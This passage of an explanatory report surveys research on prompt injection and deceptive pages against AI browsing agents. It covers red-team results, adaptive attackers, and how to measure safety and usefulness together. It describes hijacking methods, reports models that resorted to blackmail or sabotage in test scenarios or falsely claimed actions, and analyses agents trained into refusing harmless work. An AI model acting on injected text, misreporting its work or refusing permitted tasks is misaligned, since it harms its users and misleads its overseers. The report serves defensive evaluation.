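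The penalty of 10 makes the checker more cautious about approving clicks. Let p be the chance that a click is deceptive, and assume that the click is useful if it isn't deceptive. Without the adjustments, approving the click gives an average reward of (1 − p) − 10p and calling it deceptive gives p − (1 − p), both multiplied by the confidence. The checker should therefore approve only when p is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. With equal penalties, the limit would be 50 per cent. When the researchers removed the heavier penalties, the rate at which the checker approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75 to 27.5 per cent.

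They tested three agents on 200 tasks, with no checker, a small one (2 billion parameters) and a larger one (7 billion).

| Agent | No checker | Small checker | Larger checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2% deceived, 6.5% completed | 0% deceived, 33.5% completed | 0.5% deceived, 63.5% completed |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% deceived, 43.5% completed | 0% deceived, 35.5% completed | 1.5% deceived, 58% completed |
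| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4% deceived, 9.5% completed | 2.5% deceived, 36.5% completed | 1.5% deceived, 60.5% completed |

Without a checker, only UI-TARS was often deceived, while GLM clicked neither the correct element nor the deceptive one in about 86.5 per cent of tasks. The checker raised GLM's completion rate mainly by rejecting useless clicks and letting it try again.

For UI-TARS, the larger checker improved both safety and completion. The smaller one prevented every deceptive click, but the agent finished fewer tasks. The share of tasks that ended with neither a deception nor a success rose from 33 to 64.5 per cent, so much of the added safety came from the agent failing to complete tasks.

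The checker's effect on ordinary pages is unclear because the paper doesn't report how often it rejected correct clicks on them, although the test software records this. The paper describes the 200 test tasks as held out from training, but the test set has only 74 deceptive screenshots, so the remaining tasks must have used normal pages or overlapped with the other data. The paper states a limit of three steps per task but reports an average of 25 for one agent without a checker, so the agents may not have had equal numbers of tries. The headline figure, a 53.8 per cent reduction in deception, doesn't appear in the detailed results.

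Some evidence suggests that the lessons carried over to another model. When the researchers gave the written guidance to a closed model without training it, deception fell from 25 to 19.4 per cent and completion rose from 54.1 to 62.5 per cent. All four kinds of deception in the data appeared in both the training and test sets, so the researchers didn't test a new kind. They also used only still screenshots, so it's unknown how the checker would do on a live shop that changes as the agent clicks.

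### How an agent learns to refuse everything

A simple reward shows how training can make an agent timid. Suppose each task earns

R = S − hH − cN

where S is 1 if the agent completes the task, H is 1 if it causes harm, and N is 1 if it stops at a harmless page. Otherwise each is 0. The penalties are h for harm and a smaller amount, c, for a needless stop.

The table gives the average reward of three agents under three kinds of training, with h set to 10. One agent always continues, one always stops, and a selective one stops at 95 per cent of hostile pages and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Continuing completes the task if the page is harmless and causes harm if it is hostile.

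| Agent | 90% hostile pages, c = 0 | 50% hostile pages, c = 0.5 | 50% hostile pages, c = 0.5, second seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | −8.90 | −4.50 | −4.50 |
| Always stops | 0 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Stops selectively | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

When 90 per cent of the pages are hostile and stopping carries no penalty, the agent does best by always stopping. The selective agent gains 0.09 from the harmless pages but loses 0.45 on the hostile pages it misses. It would have to miss fewer than 1 per cent of hostile pages to do better than an agent that always stops. Reinforcement learning would probably teach the agent to stop every time long before it taught the agent to detect hostile pages that reliably.

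A penalty c for needless stops doesn't fix this by itself. With 90 per cent hostile pages and c at 0.5, an agent that always stops loses only 0.05 on average, while the selective agent loses 0.37. Adding harmless pages makes more difference. With equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages, the selective agent scores higher even without the penalty.

The harmless pages in training also need to resemble the hostile ones. If every hostile page has a pop-up and no harmless page does, the agent can earn a perfect score by stopping at pop-ups. It would then stop when an honest shop uses one to ask for a delivery address. *Don't Click That* shows this risk, as one version of its guidance told the checker that "as soon as the Pop-Up box appears, turn it off immediately". Retesting the checker on cases it had already got right should catch some of these rules, if those cases include harmless pop-ups.

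In the last column, an agent that stops can try another seller. I assume that doing so is safe and lets it complete the task 80 per cent of the time.

Giving up is no longer the safest way to earn a reward, because the agent gets credit for finding a safer source. But an agent that always leaves the first shop earns almost as much as one that leaves selectively. Training should therefore include tasks with only one seller, or the agent may learn to avoid unfamiliar shops even when it has no alternative.

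Even training on a balanced mix of hostile and harmless pages can leave an agent too suspicious. If a warning sign appears on 95 per cent of hostile pages and 10 per cent of harmless ones, a page with that sign has about a 90 per cent chance of being hostile in the balanced mix. If only one page in a thousand is hostile on the real web, that chance is about 0.9 per cent. Under the earlier rule for opening pages, an agent signed in to a bank should ask the user at that level of risk, but an agent trained on the balanced mix might refuse to open the page.

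### Attackers that learn with the agent

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent (Qwen3.5-4B) on form-filling tasks in a simulated web, where a language model generates each new page in response to the agent's actions. In the first stage, another model wrote the tasks and was rewarded most for those the agent completed about half the time, because an agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes.

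The second stage added an attacker that could plant one instruction per task. To score an attack, the researchers replayed a successful run up to the chosen step, added the instruction and let the agent continue. The attacker earned a reward only if the agent then failed, so it gained nothing from tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a task, 0 for failing but avoiding the action the attacker had specified, and −1 for any other failure. Refusing was therefore better than obeying the attacker but worse than finishing the task. Training also included tasks without attacks.

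| Test | Before training | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% completed | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from the training | 48.1% completed | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.0% completed | Not reported | 30.7% |

Two-thirds of the gain against the training attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any injections. The test measures completed tasks, so an agent that gets better at filling in forms will also do better under attack. An agent that skipped the first stage did almost as well against these attackers, completing 57.0 per cent of tasks, but it completed only 76.7 per cent without an attack.

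Training helped against an unfamiliar attacker, Kimi K3, but its attacks still cut the trained agent's completion rate from 81.3 to 30.7 per cent. These results also depend on a model's judgement of simulated pages. Hashmi and colleagues tested the first-stage agent in a real browser, where correct form submissions rose from 25.6 to 44.4 per cent, but they didn't test its resistance to attacks there.

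OpenAI used a similar approach on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model trained against several defending models at once. They turned ordinary tasks into attack scenarios by letting the attacker change one thing the defender would read, such as the text of a single website. Each round has four main steps:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data.
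2. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it.
3. Software and other models check that the final attack stays within the attacker's limits.
4. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.

With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Using several defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to vary its methods.

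OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. To see whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area and all the agentic coding tasks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89 per cent in the best one. This is substantial progress, but GPT-5.6 did much better against some familiar kinds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat instead of on a web page.

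OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by doing less. The company says it checked for needless refusals and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no refusal rates.

### Separating training from filters

Published figures rarely show how much protection comes from training, but OpenAI's come closest. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 without the filters and other protections around the model, fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded in scenarios from a public competition. The improvement over earlier models could still come partly from other changes between releases.

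Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of the training method. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, one that was fixed but could revise its attempts, and one that learned during training. Defenders trained against the learning attacker were the most resistant. The experiment tested only chat attacks, so the benefit may be larger or smaller on web pages.

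OpenAI has trained its browser agent in a similar way. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker that could see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't. The attacker found that a planted email could make the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new model on such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the surrounding safeguards in the same update and published no attack success rates from before or after, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

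Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for identifying prompt injections in simulated web content and refusing to comply with them. Anthropic doesn't say in its description whether Claude is also rewarded for finishing the user's task.

In Anthropic's late 2025 browser test, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant to attacks than Sonnet 4 without safeguards. Attacks succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time against both models. Improved safeguards cut the rate to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

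On Anthropic's later set of 129 scenarios, the models differed much more. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 50.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 per cent for Opus 5, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Filters can't explain that difference, but a larger or generally more capable model might resist better for reasons unrelated to injection training. Anthropic's figures don't compare the same model with and without that training.

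Google says less about training, but Parker writes that the company has trained Gemini on known attacks. Google also generates hostile test sites by having language models expand on attacks written by security researchers. It prioritizes attacks through social media posts and advertisements, and measures the attack success rate after each engineering change. Parker doesn't publish those rates, so readers can't separate the effect of training from the effects of Chrome's critic, origin limits and classifier.

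### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A filter can learn to recognise the wording of attacks without learning what makes them harmful. *InjecGuard* (2024) calls the result over-defence, meaning that the filter flags harmless text because it contains words common in injections. Two advanced filters flagged a harmless sentence containing "ignore". A repair forum that tells readers to ignore a flashing light while draining the dishwasher could cause the same mistake.

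The NotInject test consists of harmless prompts that contain trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used it to compare several filters. Granite flagged 1.8 per cent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5 per cent. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, but a filter that approved everything would too, so the result is useful only alongside a measure of how many attacks the filter catches.

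Developers can address over-defence by adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data. *CAPTURE* (2025) used 339 such examples, which combined trigger words with ordinary instructions. For a browsing agent, similar examples could include an honest clearance sale with a real deadline, or a security article that quotes a prompt injection.

Full models can show the same trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in coding tests, but also refused more legitimate ones.

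### Teaching the reasons for caution

Training on cases that resemble a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why*, which studied older Claude models that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

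| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with the discussion | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

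Showing a model the right behaviour helped a little, and adding the reasons for it helped much more. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without solving it. The model trained on advice to users did better in the audits, even though its training examples were much less like the test.

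A developer who trained an agent on ScamWorld's sites could make the same mistake, because the agent might learn to leave those sites and still pay the next fake pump shop. With examples that include reasons, the developer could explain that the shop's address is unfamiliar, its reviews appear only on its own site and the payment is irreversible, and also why the agent should order from an honest shop with an ugly website.

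The evidence that reasons help comes from a different problem, though. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. They say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

Knowing the reasons for caution may also not be enough for browsing agents, since ScamWorld's agents sometimes paid sites they could identify as scams. To test this directly, researchers could train an agent to advise shoppers about doubtful sellers, then see whether it still pays fraudulent ones on unfamiliar sites. They would need to include honest shops too, in case the training made the agent refuse to pay any seller.

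Developers might explain the principles even earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. For a browsing agent, the documents could explain why both scams and needless refusals harm users.

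### Why training still needs hard limits

Training changes how likely an agent is to make a mistake, but a hard limit on what the agent can access can prevent losses even when it makes one. If the harness has no access to the owner's bank account, a prompt injection can't get the agent to use that account, however persuasive the injection is.

An agent that resists attacks in one setting may also fail to resist them in another. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but not when it operated a computer through its screen. A spending limit in the harness would apply in both settings.

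The agent still needs judgement to decide whether an unfamiliar seller is honest, but hard limits can make it reasonable for the agent to be less timid. In the illustrative reward, with c at 0.5 and no option to ask the user or find another seller, the agent should continue when the chance that a page is hostile is below 1.5/(1.5 + h). If completing the task is worth $1 and a hostile page could cost $500, this threshold is about 0.3 per cent. A prepaid card that caps the loss at $60 raises it to about 2.4 per cent.

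Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the only shop selling a discontinued pump is fraudulent. The agent should refuse to buy the pump if it has access to the user's bank account, but buy it if it has only a prepaid card. An agent trained only with the larger penalty for fraud involving a bank account may refuse in both cases, so its training should include tasks with different spending limits, with the limit given in each task.

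## Measuring safety and usefulness together

A developer who has trained an agent to be cautious needs to know whether it now recognises hostile pages or just does less. The attack success rate can't show the difference, because an agent that stops as soon as it receives a task has a rate of zero. So does an agent that tries to obey the attacker but keeps clicking the wrong button.

### Agents too weak to do harm

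In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found many agents of the second kind. They ran copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum in a sandbox and planted injections in issues and posts, which any member of such a site could write. The user asked for something easy, such as a comment on a post. The injection told the agent to do something harmful, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account. Combining 21 attacker goals, two user tasks and two styles of injection gave 84 cases.

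Evtimov and colleagues scored each case in two ways. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had started to follow the attacker's instructions, and software checked whether the final state of the site met the attacker's goal. Attacks diverted agents in 17 to 86 per cent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in 0 to 17 per cent. The researchers call this "security through incompetence", because agents often began the attacker's task but failed to complete it.

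| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told not to obey web pages | 17% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained to give page text the lowest priority | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no added defence | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| o1, trained to give page text the lowest priority | 86% | 17% | 70% |

The first two agents had the same attack success rate, but only the first was much use to its owner. Attacks diverted the second in more than half of the cases, and a more capable model might have gone on to complete the attacker's task.

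WASP has no matched legitimate controls. The researchers also tested agents without injections, but on harder tasks from an older benchmark. GPT-4o completed 19 per cent of those and 82 per cent of WASP's own tasks under attack, so we can't tell from these results how much the injections reduced task completion. The other models they tested were GPT-4o mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) still uses WASP, testing a defence with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

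An agent's incompetence can also make real websites look safer than simulated ones. When Wu, Hong and colleagues tried some of their deceptive requests on 26 real sites, the attacks succeeded less often than in simulation, mainly because the agents struggled with the more complicated pages. In runs where the agent either complied or refused, the attacks still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

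### What to report together

Seven measures give a fuller picture:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Hostile tasks in which the attacker gets the intended result, for a stated number of attempts |
| Harm done | Average loss per hostile task, in money or exposed data |
| Completion on legitimate controls | Matched harmless tasks that the agent finishes |
| Completion under attack | Hostile tasks in which the agent still does what the user asked |
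| False alarms | Harmless links or pages that the agent refuses or a filter flags |
| Questions to the user | Questions per task, and the share that concerned a real danger |
| Cost | Time, money and computing per task |

Evaluations should report harm separately from the attack success rate, because two agents can fall for equally many attacks and lose very different amounts of money. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against scams that arrived as messages instead of web pages. On the Chinese tasks, scams succeeded against Kimi 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 about equally often (36 and 35 per cent), but the average loss per task was ¥864 for Kimi and ¥142 for Opus.

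Task completion rates measured under attack can be misleading unless they are compared with rates measured without an attack. Attacks usually distract the agent, but *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) reports that a malicious tool with a fitting name sometimes led the agent to complete more of the user's task than it otherwise would have.

False alarms are worth counting separately from task completion. *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that a weak agent fails most tasks anyway, so a fall in its completion rate is hard to see. The paper instead counts the harmless tasks that the defence blocks. Completion rates can also miss a capable agent's false alarms, because the agent may reject an honest shop and complete the order at another.

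*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how much an agent depends on approval. One is the total number of approvals the agent needs on the tasks it completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. In a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini completed only 24.3 per cent of tasks without approval, because it had to ask before every important action. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, tracks which data is untrusted and asks only when that data could influence an important action. It completed 59.1 per cent without approval.

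On WASP, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for any approvals, while the ordinary agent needed one to four per task. But an agent can upvote a post without reading it, so this result may not hold for tasks like choosing a dishwasher pump, which require reading the listings. The first measure also ignores failed tasks, so an agent that completes nothing gets a perfect score of zero approvals. Neither measure shows whether users would approve the right actions.

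Developers often leave the extra computing and human work a defence requires out of the headline result. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 33 of 41 published defences need additional computing and 10 rely on a person to step in.

These measures can be combined once a developer has estimated how often tasks involve a hostile page. Let h be that share, B the value of a completed task, C the completion rate on legitimate controls, A the completion rate under attack, and D the average harm per hostile task. The average value of a task, before subtracting the costs of questions and computing, is

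V = (1 − h)CB + h(AB − D)

False alarms have no separate term because they already reduce C or add questions. The three agents below are invented, and B is $1.

| Agent | C | A | D | Value if 1 task in 1,000 is hostile | Value if 1 in 100 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 60% | 60% | $0 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Careful | 90% | 80% | $1 | $0.90 | $0.89 |
| Bold | 98% | 70% | $50 | $0.93 | $0.48 |

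A developer who measured only harm would choose the timid agent, and one who measured only completion on controls would choose the bold one. The careful agent is the best choice once more than about one task in 600 is hostile. If a developer publishes C, A and D, others can redo this calculation for their own risks.

### Telling refusal from failure

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 505 attack tasks and paired each with a legitimate control to find out why an attack failed. Of the attack tasks, 158 use prompt injections, 187 use deceptive page designs and 160 contain harmful requests from the user. The control removes the attack and asks for the same kind of interaction for a harmless purpose. For example, if an attack tries to make the agent download a file, the control asks it to download one.

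If the attack fails and the agent completes the control, the researchers count a successful defence. If the attack fails and the agent also fails the control, they attribute the result to incapacity and leave it out of the attack success rate. Scripts on the pages record clicks and submitted text, so the same test works on any agent, including commercial ones with private logs.

The researchers tested six open-source harness set-ups with seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3-VL. Overall, 32.55 per cent of attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded less often against two commercial agents, at 16.85 per cent for Claude Computer Use on Haiku 4.5 and 15.14 per cent for Gemini Computer Use on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

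Resistance to attacks depended heavily on the harness. Agent-E resisted 84 per cent of attacks with GPT-4o, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43 per cent with the same model. Part of the difference seems to come from what each harness shows the model. In one experiment, giving Agent-E's planner the user's original request alongside the plan it normally received raised the share of remaining web attacks that it stopped at the planning stage from 19 to 44 per cent.

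Excluding tasks that agents failed through incapacity narrows the gap between harnesses. Across all seven models, the published rates imply that attacks succeeded in about 36 per cent of all tasks for Skyvern 2.0 and 12 per cent for Agent-E, a threefold difference. After the exclusions, the rates were 42 and 20 per cent, about a twofold difference, because Agent-E had failed more tasks through incapacity.

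Some pages caused harm without any persuasive text. An agent choosing a course might fill in a credit card field just because the form has one. Against the text version of Browser Use, deceptive pages succeeded 41 per cent of the time without persuasive text and 36 per cent with it. The researchers suggest that explicit attack text sometimes alerts the model.

The controls don't directly measure excessive caution. If an agent refuses a harmless download, it fails the control and is counted as unable to do the task. Tasks with failed controls are dropped, so an agent that refused everything would have no attack success rate. *Harness Matters* reports the share of tasks that remain, 85 per cent for Skyvern 2.0 and 61 per cent for Agent-E, but this figure doesn't distinguish refusals from inability.

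### An attacker that learns from near misses

WASP and *Harness Matters* use attacks written in advance. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, built an attacker that changes its methods as it goes. It works on nine simulated websites, modelled on services such as Walmart, GitHub and Slack:

1. The attacker first tries a range of attack types on a range of user tasks.
2. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then rewrites earlier attacks. It often starts from near misses, in which the agent did what the attacker wanted but undid it before finishing.
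3. A selection program estimates which new version is most likely to work, and the harness runs it.
4. Software checks the website's state to see whether the user's task succeeded, whether the harm occurred and whether it remained at the end. The results guide the next attempt.

With 100 attempts per website against each of eight models, ANGLER succeeded 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for an attacker that picked at random from the available attacks. The gain was unclear for some models. Against Qwen3-VL, ANGLER succeeded 14.6 per cent of the time and the random attacker 11.6 per cent, but two repeats of ANGLER scored 12.1 and 11.0 per cent.

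The 20.4 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how the newest models handle hostile pages. One of ANGLER's five attack types adds text to the user's own instruction, which a stranger's web page can't do. That type succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5 per cent of attempts, while none of the four types that use web pages succeeded in more than 0.5 per cent. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, no web-page type succeeded more than 2.3 per cent of the time. Several of the other models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.7-Flash and two GLM models) were much easier to hijack through web pages.

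Huang and colleagues ran ANGLER's user tasks without attacks as matched controls. Average completion was 61.9 per cent without attacks and 44.4 per cent with them. Completion fell by at least 12 percentage points for every model, including the two that web attacks almost never hijacked, although attacks on the user's instruction may explain some of the drop for those two. The controls use clean pages, so they don't show whether an agent would refuse a legitimate pop-up.

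### When harmless pages look suspicious

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, against malicious pop-ups. These look like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, so controls need to include legitimate pop-ups. Clicking the button in a malicious pop-up leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file. The benchmark records whether the agent reaches that page, interacts with it and completes the harmful action.

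The researchers retrained a detector called WARD-2B on their own attack pages. Attacks had succeeded 87 to 91.5 per cent of the time with the original version and never succeeded with the new one. But when they replaced the attacks with legitimate notices, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 per cent for agents that see only screenshots, and to 76.7 per cent for agents that also read the page's code. The retrained detector had apparently learned to treat pop-ups themselves as a sign of attack.

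Cookie banners cause similar problems. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), nearly all the false alarms from one group of defences occurred because the defences mistook a real cookie banner for a fake one.

When hostile pages are rare, most of a filter's warnings are wrong, as with the phishing addresses. Suppose an agent opens 10,000 pages, of which 10 are hostile, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those and flags 1 per cent of the rest. The filter flags about 109 pages, of which 9 are hostile. If each errand takes fifty pages, the agent's owner would see roughly one flag every two errands, and eleven in twelve flags would be false.

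If half the pages in a benchmark were hostile, 99 per cent of the same filter's flags would be correct. Developers should therefore report the two error rates separately and work out the share of correct flags for a realistic mix of pages.

Whether the agent should block flagged pages or ask about them depends on the possible loss and on the user. The table shows the total cost of handling the 109 flags, using the earlier figures of $1 for a useful page and 20 cents for a question. It leaves out the one hostile page that the filter misses.

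| Loss from a hostile page | Block all | Ask, user always right | Ask, user approves 40% of hostile pages | Open all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (signed in to a bank) | $100 | $22 | $1,822 | $4,500 |
| $60 (prepaid card) | $100 | $22 | $238 | $540 |
| $2 (no accounts) | $100 | $22 | $29 | $18 |

For the agent signed in to a bank, asking the user is better than blocking only if they approve fewer than about 2 per cent of the hostile pages. For the agent with the prepaid card, the limit is about 14 per cent. The agent without accounts does best by ignoring the filter.

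Blocking is much cheaper when another page would do. If skipping a page costs 10 cents instead of $1 because the next shop is almost as good, blocking all the flagged pages costs about $10, which is less than asking about them.

Small tests can't show that a detector's false alarm rate is as low as 1 per cent. Several detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested raised no alarms in 60 runs on clean pages and pages with cookie banners, but their true rate could still be almost 5 per cent.

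### From the link to the final action

Most tests cover only one part of a browsing task. In MalURLBench, Kong and colleagues mainly checked whether a model accepted a link. WASP, ANGLER and *Harness Matters* test what the agent does on a site the researchers chose. ScamWorld does too, although Wu and colleagues also included legitimate sites. ANGLER's agents can't leave the website, so they can't choose a safer one.

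Multiplying the results of separate link and page tests can understate how often an agent is harmed. Suppose 80 of 100 hostile pages are crude and 20 are convincing. An agent opens 10 per cent of the crude links and 90 per cent of the convincing ones. Crude pages harm it 5 per cent of the time once opened, and convincing pages 50 per cent. In a link test, the agent would open 26 per cent of hostile links, and in a page test, 14 per cent of hostile pages would harm it. The product is 3.6 per cent, but the true rate of harm is 9.4 per cent because the agent mostly opens convincing pages.

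No published benchmark appears to cover the whole path from search result to final action with matched controls. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) comes close. The agent sees titles and addresses, chooses which pages to read and then answers a question. Each question has one clean version and three poisoned versions. All four use the same background pages, and the three poisoned versions have the same number of poisoned pages. But the task ends with an answer, so the agent can't lose money or expose an account. 1Password's test runs from a link to a submitted password, but the link arrives by email, and Meller reports no results for harmless links.

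### A test of the whole path

A full-path test could use the pump errand. The agent would start with a search box and a budget, and finish by placing an order or explaining why it hadn't.

The test should pair each hostile shop with an honest one that has a similar snippet, price and page design and appears at the same rank in the results. Both might have an unfamiliar address and a pop-up. They should differ in something the agent could discover, such as independent reviews or a company registration, because otherwise even a perfect agent could only guess. The test should cover fraud, injections and attempts to leak data through links, each with its own controls.

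**Safer alternatives.** In one version of the task, several honest shops sell the pump. In another, the only seller is honest but has an ugly website, so an agent that avoids it fails. In a third, the only seller is fraudulent, and the agent should stop and explain why. Together, the three versions test whether the agent can find a safer alternative and recognize when to give up.

The site's server should record which links the agent opened, what it typed, what it bought and which permissions it granted, because the agent's own account isn't reliable enough. In the scam tests by He and colleagues, agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across 160 tasks. The harness would also log the agent's questions to the user. Running each task once with a simulated user who answers correctly and once with one who approves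 everything would show how much the agent's safety depends on the user.

Tests should let the attacker adapt the snippet and address as well as the page, within a fixed number of attempts. When Zhang and colleagues tested a detector called SnapGuard, attacks succeeded 15.9 per cent of the time with fixed pop-ups and 80.6 per cent of the time after the attacker had up to ten attempts at adapting each page. The harmless counterpart of each attack should change too, so that a detector can't score well by flagging every pop-up of the kind that attackers have started to copy.

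The agent should attempt the same errands at several levels of access: signed out, with a shop account and a $60 prepaid card, and in a browser signed in to email and a bank. As in training, the task should state what the agent can reach. An agent that behaves the same way at every level is probably too cautious with the least access or too bold with the most.

One version of the test would take 1,800 runs, with 100 matched pairs, three levels of access and three repeats. ANGLER's runs took an average of 64 to 300 seconds, depending on the model. At that rate, the test would need roughly 32 to 150 hours of agent time, plus time for the attacker's practice attempts. Running the agents in parallel would make that manageable.

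Testing on a hundred hostile shops would reveal large differences between agents, but it would not show that any one agent is very safe. The zeros in Anthropic's tests have the same limitation. To show that the rate of harm is below 1 per cent, a tester would need to run an agent on about 300 different hostile shops without a loss.
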